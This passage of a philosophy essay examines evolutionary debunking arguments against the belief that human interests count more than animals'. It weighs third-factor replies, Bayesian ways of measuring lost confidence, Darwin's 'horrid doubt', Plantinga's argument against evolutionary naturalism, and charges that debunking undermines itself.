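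A belief can be reasonable, though, even if the fact it is about didn't cause it. Tomorrow's sunrise can't have caused my belief today that it will happen. That belief is reasonable because the earth's rotation explains both the sunrises I have seen and the one to come. So we should ask whether the belief and the fact are suitably connected, and the connection may run through something that explains them both.

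Learning what caused a belief often gives no reason to doubt it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that he is called Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. White is one of several philosophers who doubt the general principles that debunkers use to get from a belief's causes to its loss of justification. The example shows why such a principle is hard to find. The memory explains the belief as fully as a pill would, so a pill can't undermine a belief simply by causing it.

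How well the human-priority belief does on this test depends on how strict the test is. The strict version requires a moral fact to help cause our belief in it. Many realists think that moral facts don't cause anything, and if they are right, all moral beliefs fail this version, including the belief that agony is bad. The belief passes a more lenient version if people put humans first because of whatever would make humans matter more. If that is intelligence, people's preferences should depend on intelligence. The experiments by Caviola and colleagues suggest that they do only in part, so most people would be responding largely to something else.

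A defender can avoid this result by saying that being human matters in itself, since people do respond to whether someone is human. But then the test can't show whether the belief is justified, because racists also respond to race, and this doesn't justify them in thinking that race matters. The defender still needs a reason to think that species is morally important.

### Would its truth be a coincidence?

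Street's image of the boat suggests a third diagnosis, that an off-track belief could be true only by coincidence, because nothing connects the way we came to hold it with whatever makes it true. In an example from the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, a man announces that there are exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish in the sea. Even if you have no idea how many there are, you can dismiss his claim once you learn that he took the number from the American trade deficit.

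*Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2024) compares evolution's influence on morality to spinning a roulette wheel, which would be a bad way to choose beliefs even if it sometimes landed on a true one.

However, people can be justified in a belief that is true by coincidence. Suppose a clock stopped at ten past four yesterday, and you look at it at ten past four today. You are right about the time by luck, but if you had no reason to suspect the clock, your belief was reasonable. You lose your justification only when you learn that the clock has stopped. This fits the debunker's aims quite well, because people who have never thought about where their belief in human priority came from may be justified in holding it and may lose that justification when they learn about tribalism or the meat paradox.

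Being lucky to have evidence is also different from being lucky to be right. An archaeologist who trips over an inscribed stone might easily have missed it, but what she learns from the inscription is not a lucky guess. Similarly, people might never have thought about animals if they had been born somewhere else, but this alone doesn't discredit what they think.

### Third-factor replies

Some realists argue that the supposed coincidence has an explanation. David Enoch points out that natural selection led people to value survival and things that promote it. Survival is generally good, he says, so the values that selection produced are roughly correct. Selection didn't have to respond to moral truth for this to happen. Survival is a "third factor", which explains why we have certain moral beliefs and also helps to make them true.

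Erik Wielenberg has a similar reply about rights. Evolution gave humans minds that can reason and form beliefs about rights, and according to Wielenberg any creature with such a mind has rights. So any creature that believes it has rights is correct.

Critics say that these replies beg the question. Jaquet objects that a realist can't take it for granted that survival is good, because that belief is one of the most promising targets for evolutionary debunking. Koon defends a general rule behind this objection, called the independence requirement, under which you must not use an ability to check itself if you have evidence that it is unreliable. Someone who learns that a drug has impaired their mathematical reasoning can use what they know about drugs to work out how bad the problem is, but not their mathematical intuitions. Koon compares a realist who breaks the rule to an astrologer who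 defends her horoscopes by saying that she has read in the stars that they are reliable.

Realists can answer that we also have to use our eyes to find out whether our eyes are reliable, and nobody thinks we should stop trusting them. Vavova develops this into a dilemma about how much a debunker can ask us to set aside. Andrew Moon has tried to state the conditions under which a third-factor reply is legitimate, but Klenk (2017) argues in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat Due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* that moral realism doesn't meet those conditions.

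The dispute is easier to resolve when the critic targets only the human-priority belief. The critic accepts many other moral beliefs, so the defender may use them too, provided they don't depend on the suspect intuition. Enoch's assumption meets this condition, but it doesn't help the defender, because if survival is good, it is presumably good for pigs too. Wielenberg's assumption would show that humans have rights, but not that their interests count for more than similar interests of animals.

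A third-factor reply in defense of human priority would need the assumption that some feature of humans, such as the ability to cooperate, gives their interests extra weight. Koon's rule forbids using the suspect intuition to support that assumption.

### Does selection explain anyone's beliefs?

Hanson (2017), in *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, rejects the comparison between evolution and belief pills. She borrows the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a classroom where every child can read at third-grade level because the school admits only children who can. The admissions policy explains why the room contains good readers, but not how any particular child learned to read. Similarly, Hanson argues, natural selection explains why the world contains people with certain moral tendencies, since people with those tendencies had more children. It doesn't explain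 how you came to your own moral beliefs, as a belief pill would.

Hanson thinks this also answers the claim that we would have had different beliefs if evolution had gone differently. Darwin wrote that if humans lived like hive-bees, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". But if our ancestors had lived like that, different people would have been born, and their existence would not show that you or I could easily have believed that.

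Some philosophers of biology think that selection can explain the traits of individuals. Karen Neander argues that you have opposable thumbs because your parents did, and they had them because their parents did, and so on back to ancestors in whom a series of mutations had built up. She thinks we can't explain that series without selection. Hanson replies that even here selection works by changing how common a trait is, so it is still nothing like a pill. Arjomand (2026), in *Quantification, Predication, and Epistemic Defeat*, disagrees, arguing that selection is part of what causes each person to have the moral beliefs they do, and that this threatens those beliefs.

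Learning how something was selected can give us a reason to distrust it, even though Hanson is right that selection doesn't put beliefs into anyone's head. Suppose a careless factory makes bathroom scales with random errors, and a shop stocks only the ones that make its customers feel slim. The shop's policy doesn't cause any scale to read too low, since it only determines which scales are on the shelf. A customer who learns of the policy should still doubt the reading, but would have less reason to if the factory had tested every scale for accuracy. Likewise, how much we should doubt our moral tendencies depends on whether we have grounds to trust them apart from the fact that they helped our ancestors.

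The objection also has little force against Jaquet's two arguments, because dissonance and tribalism are both supposed to influence how each person thinks today.

Hanson also argues from probability. If someone draws a card at random, the chance that it is an ace is 1 in 13. If you learn that it is a heart, the chance is still 1 in 13, because suit has nothing to do with rank. Likewise, if a moral belief's usefulness has nothing to do with its truth, learning that it was useful shouldn't make us think it less likely to be true.

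This is correct, but it leaves out the evidence we started with. Suppose a friend looks at the card and tells you it is an ace, so you are fairly sure it is. Then you learn that your friend would have said "ace" whatever the card was. You should go back to thinking the chance of an ace is 1 in 13. People who find it obvious that humans matter more are relying on that feeling as you relied on your friend. The debunker tries to show that they would have had the feeling even if humans did not matter more. If the debunker is right, they should become less confident.

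### How much confidence to give up

Jaquet, following the philosopher Shaun Nichols, proposes that we subtract. Let C1 be a person's confidence that humans matter more, C2 the part of it that comes from tribalism, and C3 the part that comes from dissonance. The confidence that remains justified is then

C1 − (C2 + C3).

Suppose someone starts with a confidence of 0.9, where 1 is certainty, and each of the two influences contributes 0.3. The formula gives 0.9 − (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

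Someone with a confidence of 0.3 thinks the belief is probably false, because they see a 70 per cent chance that humans don't matter more. But the debunker has only removed reasons for the belief, and has given no evidence against it. Also, if each influence contributed 0.5, the result would be −0.1, which is not a possible degree of confidence.

The formula also assumes that the two influences add up. If either tribalism or dissonance alone would have made someone 0.9 confident, then removing only one of them would not change their confidence.

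Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives more sensible results. We treat the intuition that humans matter more as evidence and ask how likely a person would be to have it if humans did matter more, and how likely if they didn't. These probabilities describe our uncertainty about which moral view is correct, so they make sense even if the correct view is a necessary truth.

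Suppose that you start with even odds, and that you would be 90 per cent likely to have the intuition if the belief were true. If you would be only 10 per cent likely to have it if the belief were false, your confidence after taking the intuition into account should be

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

A debunking argument raises the 10 per cent figure because it gives reasons why people would have the intuition even if the belief were false. The table shows the effect.

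| Chance of having the intuition if the belief is true | Chance of having it if the belief is false | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.6 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.5 |

In the last row, the intuition is equally likely whether the belief is true or false, so it is no evidence and your confidence stays at 0.5. However strong the influence of tribalism or dissonance, your confidence falls below 0.5 only if the intuition is *more* likely when the belief is false. In the middle row, the intuition is still some evidence for the belief. Jaquet is therefore right that an influence can weaken a belief without being its only cause, but the size of the loss depends on how much more likely the intuition still is when the belief is true than when it is false.

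Discrediting the intuition also doesn't weaken other evidence. Suppose you know an argument for human priority that doesn't depend on the intuition and triples the odds that the belief is true. With the intuition at full strength, the odds are 27 to 1 in favour of the belief, a confidence of about 0.96. If the intuition turns out to be worthless, the odds fall to 3 to 1, or 0.75. Without the argument, they would fall to even.

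The even odds are an assumption, because Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising a starting probability and doesn't supply one. If you thought before consulting the intuition that there was only a 20 per cent chance that humans matter more, a completely discredited intuition would leave you at 20 per cent. Some people will say that equal weight for like interests is the natural starting point, because unequal treatment needs a reason. Others will say that this is just another moral intuition and needs examining as much as the one about humans.

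No one knows the figures that should go in the table, and the evidence that tribalism and dissonance cause the belief is incomplete. To include this doubt in the calculation, suppose you think the debunking explanation has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, you would be 90 per cent likely to have the intuition even if the belief were false. If it is wrong, you would be only 10 per cent likely to have the intuition if the belief were false. The average is 50 per cent, so starting from even odds, your confidence should be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. On these assumptions, a debunking explanation that is as likely to be wrong as right would still remove most of the support that the intuition seemed to give.

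## The charge that debunking undermines evolutionary theory

Some philosophers think that debunkers who appeal to evolution discredit their own premises, because evolved minds also produced the theory of evolution. The suspicion that evolved minds are unreliable goes back to Darwin, although he did not apply it to evolutionary theory.

### Darwin's "horrid doubt"

In July 1881, Darwin wrote to William Graham, the philosopher who wrote *The Creed of Science*, about a "horrid doubt" whether the convictions of a mind that had developed from the minds of lower animals "are of any value or at all trustworthy". He asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey.

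Darwin's horrid doubt is about the "inward conviction" that the universe is not the result of chance, which he has just told Graham he shares. The Darwin Correspondence Project has published the full letter as *To William Graham 3 July 1881*. People often quote the lines about the doubt alone, as if Darwin had come to doubt everything he believed.

Wollen (2021), in *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context*, traced the doubt through Darwin's other writings and found the same restriction. In 1860 Darwin wrote to the botanist Asa Gray that the question of God and design was too deep for the human intellect, and that a dog might as well speculate on the mind of Newton. In his autobiography he wondered whether we can trust an evolved mind "when it draws such grand conclusions", meaning conclusions about God. In August 1881 he told the civil servant Thomas Farrer that he had little faith in human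 intuitions, because the human mind had developed, "as I cannot doubt", from an animal one. Wollen points out that Darwin would have contradicted himself within that sentence if he had meant his doubt to cover evolution.

Darwin's doubt was therefore a local debunking argument. It applied only to beliefs about abstruse questions of metaphysics and theology, and to beliefs people hold on intuition instead of evidence. The human-priority belief usually rests on intuition, so it is more like the convictions Darwin distrusted than like his theory.

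Graham was not persuaded. In his reply, *From William Graham* (1881), he said he could think of all sorts of arguments against intuition, such as that people cannot settle the facts by comparing their intuitions as they can by comparing what they see. But he did not see how evolution strengthened these arguments. Human reasoning also developed from the minds of animals, he said, and nobody trusted it less because of that. He asked why evolution should cast suspicion on the faculty that gives reasoning its data. This is a good question, and a debunker can't answer it by repeating that intuition evolved.

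### From some beliefs to all of them

Without Darwin's restriction, the doubt turns into a much more ambitious argument:

1. We should not trust evolved cognition, meaning the ways of perceiving, remembering and reasoning that natural selection gave us.
2. Evolutionary theory is a product of evolved cognition.
3. So we should not trust evolutionary theory, or any debunking argument built on it.

Arthur Balfour, a philosopher who later became British prime minister, made this charge in 1879. Oppy quotes the central passage in *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason*. According to Balfour, evolutionists start from certain basic beliefs and infer from them that natural causes produce all beliefs. They must conclude that any belief is doubtful, including the ones they started from. Balfour called this position "self-destructive", because the grounds for doubting the basic beliefs depend on those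 same beliefs being certain.

Oppy answers that nobody needs to be certain of them. We can believe in evolution because it is much more plausible than its rivals, be very nearly sure of it, and still admit that we could be wrong. This reply is sufficient if "doubtful" only means "less than certain", but it wouldn't be if evolution gave us reason to think our beliefs are no more likely to be true than false.

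An argument is self-undermining if its conclusion takes away the justification for one of its own premises. In *Global Evolutionary Arguments*, Machuca follows the philosopher Richard Fumerton in distinguishing this fault from contradiction. Evolution might have made our minds unreliable, but an argument that used those minds could never justify us in believing this.

### Plantinga's argument

Since the early 1990s the Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga has developed the charge more fully than anyone else. Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, states it with three letters:

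- **R** is the claim that our cognitive faculties, such as perception, memory and reason, are reliable. Roughly, this means that the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true.
- **N** is naturalism, the claim that there is no such person as God or anything like God.
- **E** is the claim that humans and their faculties evolved in the way that current theory describes.

He argues that P(R | N and E), the probability that our faculties are reliable if N and E are both true, is either low or "inscrutable", meaning we cannot tell what it is.

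Plantinga argues against believing in both naturalism and evolution. He doesn't object to evolution itself, including our descent from apes, because he thinks God could have directed it to produce creatures capable of knowledge. Someone who believes this has a reason to expect our cognitive faculties to be reliable. If nobody directed evolution, however, we have those faculties because they led to useful behaviour, and it is an open question whether useful behaviour requires true beliefs.

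To keep our good opinion of ourselves out of the matter, Plantinga asks us to imagine creatures like us on another planet. Their beliefs might be related to their behaviour in four ways:

- Their beliefs do not cause their behaviour at all.
- Their beliefs cause behaviour, but what the beliefs are about makes no difference. A shout can set off an avalanche because it is loud, whatever the words mean. In the same way, a pattern of firing neurons might move an animal's muscles through its electrical properties, whatever the animal believes.
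- What they believe does affect their behaviour, but it makes them less likely to survive.
- What they believe affects their behaviour and helps them survive. This is the common-sense view.

In the first two cases selection can't favour true beliefs, because whether a belief is true has no effect on what the creature does. Plantinga considers the third too unlikely to matter. Even in the fourth, a false belief can lead to the right action, as it did for Nanay's man who mistook a cake for a tiger. Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who meets a tiger. Paul might want to pet it and believe that running away is the best way to do so. Or he might think he is about to run a race and that the tiger is the starting signal.

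Paul is unlikely to be so lucky in everything he does, so Plantinga also describes a more systematic error, in which Paul thinks all the plants and animals around him are witches. When he sees a tiger, he believes this witch is dangerous, so he runs. Nearly all his beliefs about plants and animals are false, yet he behaves just as we would.

Plantinga then puts rough figures on the argument. He gives a 30 per cent chance that what the creatures believe affects their behaviour, and in that case he allows, as a concession, a 90 per cent chance that their faculties are reliable. There is a 70 per cent chance that what they believe has no effect, and then only a 20 per cent chance of reliability. The overall probability is

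(0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.41.

Plantinga calls the idea of an exact calculation "laughable", and says in a footnote that other figures would not change the result much. But one of his own alternatives raises the probability from below a half to 0.55. This is the figure if the creatures' beliefs are as likely as not to affect what they do: (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.55. So the result depends largely on how plausible we find the idea that our beliefs have no influence on what we do. Plantinga thinks this is very plausible if humans are purely physical. Many people would say that they go to the fridge because they believe there is food in it, and that a theory of the mind that denies this must be mistaken.

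Plantinga next argues from this probability to a defeater for R. Suppose you buy a thermometer and then learn that the factory's owner hates modern technology and deliberately makes some instruments that don't work. You don't know how likely it is that yours works, but if you had no other information about the temperature, you wouldn't rely on it. Plantinga thinks people who accept N and E are in the same position with their own minds. They have a reason to doubt R, and therefore a reason to doubt every belief their faculties produce, including N and E.

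Plantinga argues that testing our faculties can't remove the doubt about them, because we would need those same faculties to read the results. He quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who said that if a man's honesty is in question, it is ridiculous to take his own word for it. Plantinga concludes that nothing can overturn this reason for doubting our faculties, and that nobody who understands the argument can rationally accept both naturalism and evolution.

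One could object that the argument also comes from the faculties it discredits, so we needn't trust it either. In a passage that Machuca quotes, Plantinga agrees but doesn't think this helps, because once we stop trusting the argument, we go back to trusting our minds and believing N and E, which gives us the same reason for doubt again. He suggests that after repeating this a few times, we might give up and play backgammon, as David Hume did.

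### A thousand independent beliefs

Some naturalists say that having a belief is having a certain arrangement of neurons, so what we believe affects what we do. Plantinga replies that the arrangement would move the muscles in the same way whether the belief was true or false. Knowing that the belief is useful therefore doesn't tell us whether it is true, and he puts the chance that it is true at about 0.5. He then imagines a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs of this kind. For its faculties to count as reliable, he says, at least three quarters of those beliefs would have to be true.

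This is like tossing a fair coin 1,000 times and getting at least 750 heads. The average would be 500. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that average, is √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16, so 750 is almost 16 standard deviations above the average. Plantinga gives the probability as less than 10⁻⁵⁸. Even for a single faculty that produced only 100 beliefs, the chance that at least 75 were true would be less than one in a million.

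The arithmetic is right, but the tiny figure depends on our beliefs being independent of one another, as coin tosses are. Many of our beliefs come from the same source and tend to be right or wrong together. If you see this tree correctly, you will probably see the one beside it correctly too. In Plantinga's own example of the witches, one mistake makes a whole set of beliefs false.

Suppose instead that the 1,000 beliefs come in ten groups of 100, and that each group is either all true or all false. Any given belief still has a 50 per cent chance of being true. But the creature now needs only at least eight of the ten groups to be true, and the probability of that is (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or about 5.5 per cent. If all 1,000 beliefs were true or false together, the probability would be 50 per cent.

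This shows that the astronomical odds come from an assumption we have no reason to accept, though not that the creature's faculties are likely to be reliable. Without that assumption, the argument rests on the figure of 0.5 for each belief.

Fitelson and Sober (1998) give a reason to doubt that figure too in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*. If you already know that a storm is approaching, a low barometer reading gives you no further information about whether it will rain tomorrow, but barometers can still be useful for predicting rain. Similarly, once we know that a belief led to useful behaviour, we may learn nothing more about why it spread by finding out that it was true. But true beliefs could still be more likely to spread than false ones, because they are more likely to lead to useful behaviour.

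Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief*, argues that selection would favour true beliefs even if what we believe had no effect on what we do. He thinks there are conceptual links between behaviour and what a belief is about. For example, if a brain state regularly sends a thirsty animal to the river, it would be very odd to call that state the belief that the river is dry. If what an animal believes depends partly on how the belief would lead it to act, selection for brain states that lead to successful action will tend to favour true beliefs too. This is a better answer to Paul's ideas about petting tigers than to his belief in witches, since someone who sees a witch in every tree may act just like someone who sees only trees.

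### Fitelson and Sober's objections

Fitelson and Sober give another answer to the witch example, which is that selection can act only on variations that actually occur. Zebras would be safer from lions if they had machine guns, but that variation never occurred, so selection could not favor it. To show that useful false beliefs were as likely to evolve as useful true ones, Plantinga would have to show that some of our ancestors had minds that produced such false beliefs. He mentions one possible case, religion, which naturalists themselves consider false but widespread and perhaps useful. But people who believe in spirits usually also have many true beliefs about their surroundings, such as where the river is, so the example shows only that some false beliefs can exist alongside many true ones.

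Another objection is that no single figure can describe how reliable our minds are. We may be very good at seeing nearby objects and bad at philosophy, and Fitelson and Sober say we should expect roughly that if our minds evolved. Psychologists have also found systematic errors in human reasoning, which are harder to explain if a perfect designer made our minds.

Plantinga can use this point to support his own argument. According to Machuca, he has argued that even if selection favoured reliable perception and memory, this would not extend to scientific beliefs such as E. Prehistoric hunters did not need to know about common descent. But selection didn't have to favour a belief in evolution, or a separate faculty for discovering it. As Fitelson and Sober say, a rule of inference that helps people avoid tigers may also work in quantum physics. Scientists rely on observation and mutual criticism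 to find out whether it does.

Fitelson and Sober also question the step from a low probability to a defeater. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from an ordinary pack is only 1 in 52, but someone who draws it doesn't conclude that something is wrong with the pack. Similarly, R could be improbable given N and E alone, and we could still have good reason to believe all three. An inscrutable probability need not be a defeater either. Most people who know that birds fly have no idea how probable that makes the theory of relativity, but this gives them no reason to doubt relativity. Merricks (2002) questions the same step in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*.

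The comparison with birds is unfair to Plantinga, because flying birds have nothing to do with relativity, whereas the origin of a faculty has a great deal to do with whether it works, as his thermometer example shows. But the example works only because you have no other information about the temperature. With a second thermometer from a better factory, you could check the first. Plantinga replies that we would have to use our faculties to find and assess any other reasons to believe they are reliable. This reply has some force when all our faculties are in doubt, because we then have no independent way to check them, but when only one is in doubt, we may have several.

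Fitelson and Sober add that even a defeater for R would not defeat every belief. If R means that, say, 90 per cent of our beliefs are true, we could doubt R and still think that at least half of them are. A historian may suspect that a tenth of what she has written is wrong and still have excellent evidence for a particular date. This is a fair point about mild doubt, but it doesn't help much against Plantinga's stronger claim. The creature with 1,000 beliefs would probably have about 500 true ones, but if it couldn't tell which were true, it would have no reason to trust any of them.

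In his reply, *Probability and defeaters*, Plantinga (2003) concedes that he confused the probability of R in itself with its probability given what we already know. He made this error in a "preliminary argument" that N and E are probably false. He maintains that it does not affect his main argument, the one I have been following here.

Fitelson and Sober doubt that belief in God solves the problem. A believer can say that God would not have given us deceptive minds, but has to rely on their own mind to reach that conclusion. Neither the believer nor the naturalist can refute someone who doubts everything at once. They think evolution does give us a reason to admit that our theories may be wrong and to test them carefully.

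Plantinga's solution also depends on a belief that humans are special. He trusts our faculties because, according to Christian tradition, God made humans in his own image and so made them capable of knowledge. That is close to the cosmic version of the belief. It may be true, and Plantinga has other reasons for his faith. But someone asking whether evolution discredits such beliefs can hardly use one of them to restore confidence in the human mind.

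### Circular or self-defeating

Park argues in *Problems with Using Evolutionary Theory in Philosophy* that philosophers run into problems when they use evolutionary theory either to defend or to attack the reliability of our faculties. Some say our faculties must be reliable because animals with true beliefs survive better. This is circular, since we have to rely on our faculties to know anything about natural selection. Others say our faculties are unreliable because selection favours survival over truth. This is self-defeating, since unreliable faculties would give us no reason to believe in natural selection. Park considers circularity the lesser fault because a circular argument merely fails to convince those who reject its conclusion, whereas a self-defeating one involves a contradiction.

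Machuca describes the same two problems but is less willing to dismiss the sceptic. Without believing the premises, a sceptic can borrow them from people who trust their own reason and show those people where their reasoning leads. If it leads to doubts about reason, perhaps the fault is in reason rather than the sceptic. Machuca raises the possibility that we should suspend judgment about whether our minds are reliable.

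A critic of speciesism can't escape this problem by suspending judgment about every human faculty, because the critic would then have no view on whether pigs feel pain or whether people's preference for humans evolved.

Park's criticism is sound against debunking arguments whose conclusion is about our minds as a whole, but he applies it to debunking arguments in general. He takes his model of such an argument from Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt: we believe something by intuition, there is an evolutionary explanation of the intuition, and "evolution is not a truth-tracking process", so the belief is unjustified. Anyone who accepts that last premise without qualification does have a problem with science. But a critic of human priority can avoid it in the same way as Hoffman's difficulty, by claiming only that evolution did not respond to the truth *about whose interests count for more*.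 The theory of evolution contains no claims about that, so the weaker premise gives us no reason to doubt the theory.

### The step a local debunker rejects

The original charge starts from the premise that we should not trust evolved cognition. This could mean that we should trust no evolved process, or only that we should distrust some of them. The critic of human priority accepts only the weaker claim, which undermines evolutionary theory only if biologists reached the theory through the process the critic distrusts. Biologists reached it by comparing fossils, bodies and genes, and the feeling that humans matter more did not help them do so.

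We often distrust our faculties selectively. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has tails. We can measure them with a ruler and find that they are equal. We need our evolved eyes to read the ruler, but nobody thinks that this undermines the discovery. We stop trusting our eyes about lines with arrowheads but still trust them about the marks on a ruler. Plantinga also accepts this kind of distrust. He says that envy, hatred, greed and a mother's love can distort faculties that otherwise work properly. He could add tribalism to that list without giving up his belief in God.

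We can test whether a debunking argument undermines itself by accepting its conclusion, giving up the beliefs it debunks, and checking whether its premises have lost any support. If I stop believing that a man's pain matters more than a pig's equal pain, fossils are still just as good evidence for evolution. Jaquet and Cova's questionnaire results about meat-eaters still stand, and it is still true that most of the children saved the hundred dogs. But if I stop trusting any of my faculties, I have no reason to believe in fossils or questionnaires. The critic of human priority therefore avoids the loop that catches Plantinga's naturalist, whose doubt about all his faculties removes the support for that doubt.

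However, this restriction means the critic can no longer object to the intuition just because it evolved, or because natural selection favours survival over truth, since both points apply equally to eyesight. The critic therefore needs a specific answer to Graham's question. The best one available is that our ancestors suffered for their mistakes about leopards but not for their mistakes about pigs, which harmed the pigs instead. Jaquet's objections about tribalism and dissonance avoid this problem because they are not evolutionary.

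## Whether the debunker's own standards of reasoning survive

Every debunking argument concludes that a belief is unjustified, and empirical evidence alone cannot establish that. A critic of the human-priority belief therefore also needs an epistemic principle, a rule about what people ought to believe, such as "don't trust an intuition that you would have had whether or not it was true". Evolution may have shaped which rules of this kind we find convincing. If an evolutionary origin discredits our moral intuitions, perhaps it also discredits our intuitions about what we ought to believe, including the critic's principle.

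### Rules of reasoning may have evolved too

Vavova uses an example from Street to explain the worry about the debunker's own standards of reasoning. Suppose that every tiger your ancestors met ate meat. Natural selection favoured people who took this as a reason to expect the next tiger to eat meat, because the expectation was usually right and kept them alive. Whether past tigers objectively gave them a reason to expect this apparently made no difference to their survival.

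Kyriacou, in *Are Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Self-Debunking?* (2016), turns this into a charge of self-defeat:

1. Debunkers reject objective normative facts, meaning facts about what people ought to do or think, because evolutionary theory has no need of them.
2. Facts about justification are normative too. To call a belief unjustified is to say that people ought not to hold it.
3. So debunkers must also reject facts about justification.
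4. Without such facts, no belief is justified or unjustified. Debunkers can't say that moral beliefs are unjustified, or that anyone is justified in believing in evolution.

Kyriacou directs this charge at Kahane's epistemic premise, arguing that the claim that evolution doesn't track evaluative truth is itself evaluative and so fails its own test. This seems wrong as it stands. Whether a process responds to a certain kind of truth is a question about the process, just as whether a fuel gauge responds to the fuel level is a question about the gauge. The charge works better against the next step, from "this process doesn't respond to the truth" to "you shouldn't believe what it produces", because that step does make an evaluative claim. Debunkers could exempt this principle from their own test, but Kyriacou points out that their only reason would be that their argument needs it.

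Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins have tried to find a better test of which beliefs survive. Under their test, which they call "Milvian Bridge", we can trust beliefs of a certain kind if the facts they describe help to explain why holding them was useful. Beliefs about tigers pass, while beliefs about gods and objective moral facts fail. The name comes from the battle that the emperor Constantine supposedly won in 312 because Christianity was true. Faith may have raised his soldiers' morale, but it would have done so even if Christianity were false.

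Kyriacou objects that the debunker's principle fails its own test, because our ancestors' survival hardly depended on whether the principle was true. One reply is that nobody inherited the principle, just as Newton didn't inherit the law of gravity, and that people can use inherited abilities to discover things that never mattered to their ancestors. Kyriacou answers that this doesn't help if there are no facts about justification to discover.

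His charge assumes that facts about justification, if there are any, are not facts of some more ordinary kind. The philosopher Chris Heathwood disagrees. He thinks calling a belief reasonable only means that it is probable given the evidence. If so, ancestors who were good at judging probabilities were also good at judging what was reasonable to believe. Another possibility is constructivism about justification, the view that people make the standards. Kyriacou asks why anyone should obey standards that people merely made, and what we should do when people make different ones.

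He sets both views aside without refuting them, and concludes only that debunkers should explain what they think justification is. A critic of human priority could accept Heathwood's view and say that the intuition doesn't raise the probability that humans matter more. That claim doesn't require a separate kind of fact about justification.

### Self-defeat doesn't restore the belief

Koon defends debunkers against the charge that their argument also undermines their own standards of reasoning, even if there are objective facts about justification. One of his replies is that biologists have good grounds for thinking that moral instincts evolved to help people cooperate, but hardly anyone has studied how our rules of reasoning evolved. So, he argues, nobody can yet say that selection favoured those rules for something other than their truth.

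Koon doesn't want to depend on this gap, because later research might fill it. The rules may have spread because they led to true beliefs about the world, or because they helped members of a tribe agree with one another, whether or not what they agreed on was true. In either case, selection would not have favoured true beliefs about the rules themselves.

These two possibilities are less alike than Koon suggests. If a rule spread because it led to true beliefs about tigers, anyone who wants true beliefs has a good reason to follow it, even if our ancestors never thought about epistemology. Putting humans first could have spread without leading anyone to true beliefs, so its spread gives us no comparable reason to do it. But if our rules of reasoning spread only because they kept the tribe in agreement, the debunker's position is harder to defend.

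Koon's main reply is a story about Eric, who has just formed opinions on several difficult moral questions. He then learns that he has taken Stopsucarin, an imaginary drug that distorts all reasoning about what people ought to do or believe, although the person taking it feels perfectly normal. Eric decides that he can't trust his new moral opinions and suspends judgment. This seems sensible, but if the self-defeat charge were sound, we could use the same reasoning to show that he should keep them:

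- If the drug undermines Eric's new moral opinions, it also undermines his new opinions about what he ought to believe.
- One of these is the principle that he shouldn't trust the moral opinions he formed under the drug.
- So he shouldn't accept that principle.
- Without it, learning about the drug doesn't undermine his moral opinions after all.

Koon thinks the last step is mistaken, because losing the principle doesn't make Eric's moral opinions trustworthy again. Eric now has reason to doubt both, so his safest course is to suspend judgment about them. Likewise, if a debunking argument undermines its own principle, the moral beliefs it was meant to discredit remain in doubt.

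I find this persuasive, but Eric has an advantage over the rest of us. Koon stipulates that the drug doesn't affect people's ability to learn facts about it, and Eric can read the label on the bottle. Someone who doubts all their standards of reasoning has nothing like that label, and can't say whether the evidence about evolution should count against them. Koon also accepts the odd result that Eric ought to suspend judgment but can't rationally be confident that he ought to.

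Koon suggests that even if nobody is entitled to accept an argument's premises, the evidence it draws attention to may itself undermine a belief. Someone with a high fever may be too confused to follow a doctor's explanation of their confusion, but they still have good reason not to trust their own judgment. The philosopher Andrew Moon, whom Machuca cites, also argues that a self-defeating argument can still defeat other beliefs. So a defender of human priority can't save the belief just by showing that the critic's argument undermines itself.

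Koon adds that the charge of inconsistency applies only to people who believe in objective facts about justification and use evolution to attack objective moral facts. Constructivists can easily explain how people know about standards that people made. Error theorists, who think that all claims about what we ought to do or believe are false, can say that the argument merely exposes a conflict among our rules. They would expect such conflicts if natural selection produced the rules, since it doesn't favour consistency for its own sake. Most critics of speciesism can't accept this last reply, because error theorists can't say that we ought to treat pigs better.

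### What we may assume about morality

The independence requirement, which stops us from using a suspect ability to check itself, is often reasonable. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova imagines someone telling an optometrist that his colour vision must be fine because a chair is blue and looks blue to him. But debunkers can ask us to set aside too much.

In her earlier paper, Vavova distinguishes two rules a debunker might use. The first tells us to give up a belief if we have no good independent reason to think it true, and the second if we have good reason to think it mistaken. When we have neither kind of reason, only the first rule tells us to give up the belief.

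Under the first rule, doubt about morality quickly becomes doubt about everything. We can test our eyes against our ears, but if we set aside all our senses at once, we have nothing left to test them with. We also lose the evidence for evolution, which is irrelevant anyway because a sceptic who had never heard of Darwin could have made the same demand. So Vavova thinks the debunker should use the second rule and give us positive evidence that our moral beliefs are mistaken.

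For this the debunker needs a premise that Vavova calls "Gap", which is that the true moral beliefs and the evolutionarily useful ones are not the same. Most people would accept it. Having as many children as possible might be good for spreading our genes, but few people think morality requires it. Vavova asks how we know this, and her answer leads to a dilemma:

- *We may use our moral beliefs.* Then we can accept Gap, but we can also work out where evolution led us right and where it led us wrong. Pain is bad and evolution inclined us to think so, so we can keep that belief and use it to correct others.
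- *We may not use our moral beliefs.* Then, for all we know, morality could be about throwing ourselves off cliffs. We can't tell whether the true beliefs differ from the useful ones, so we have no reason to think we are mistaken.

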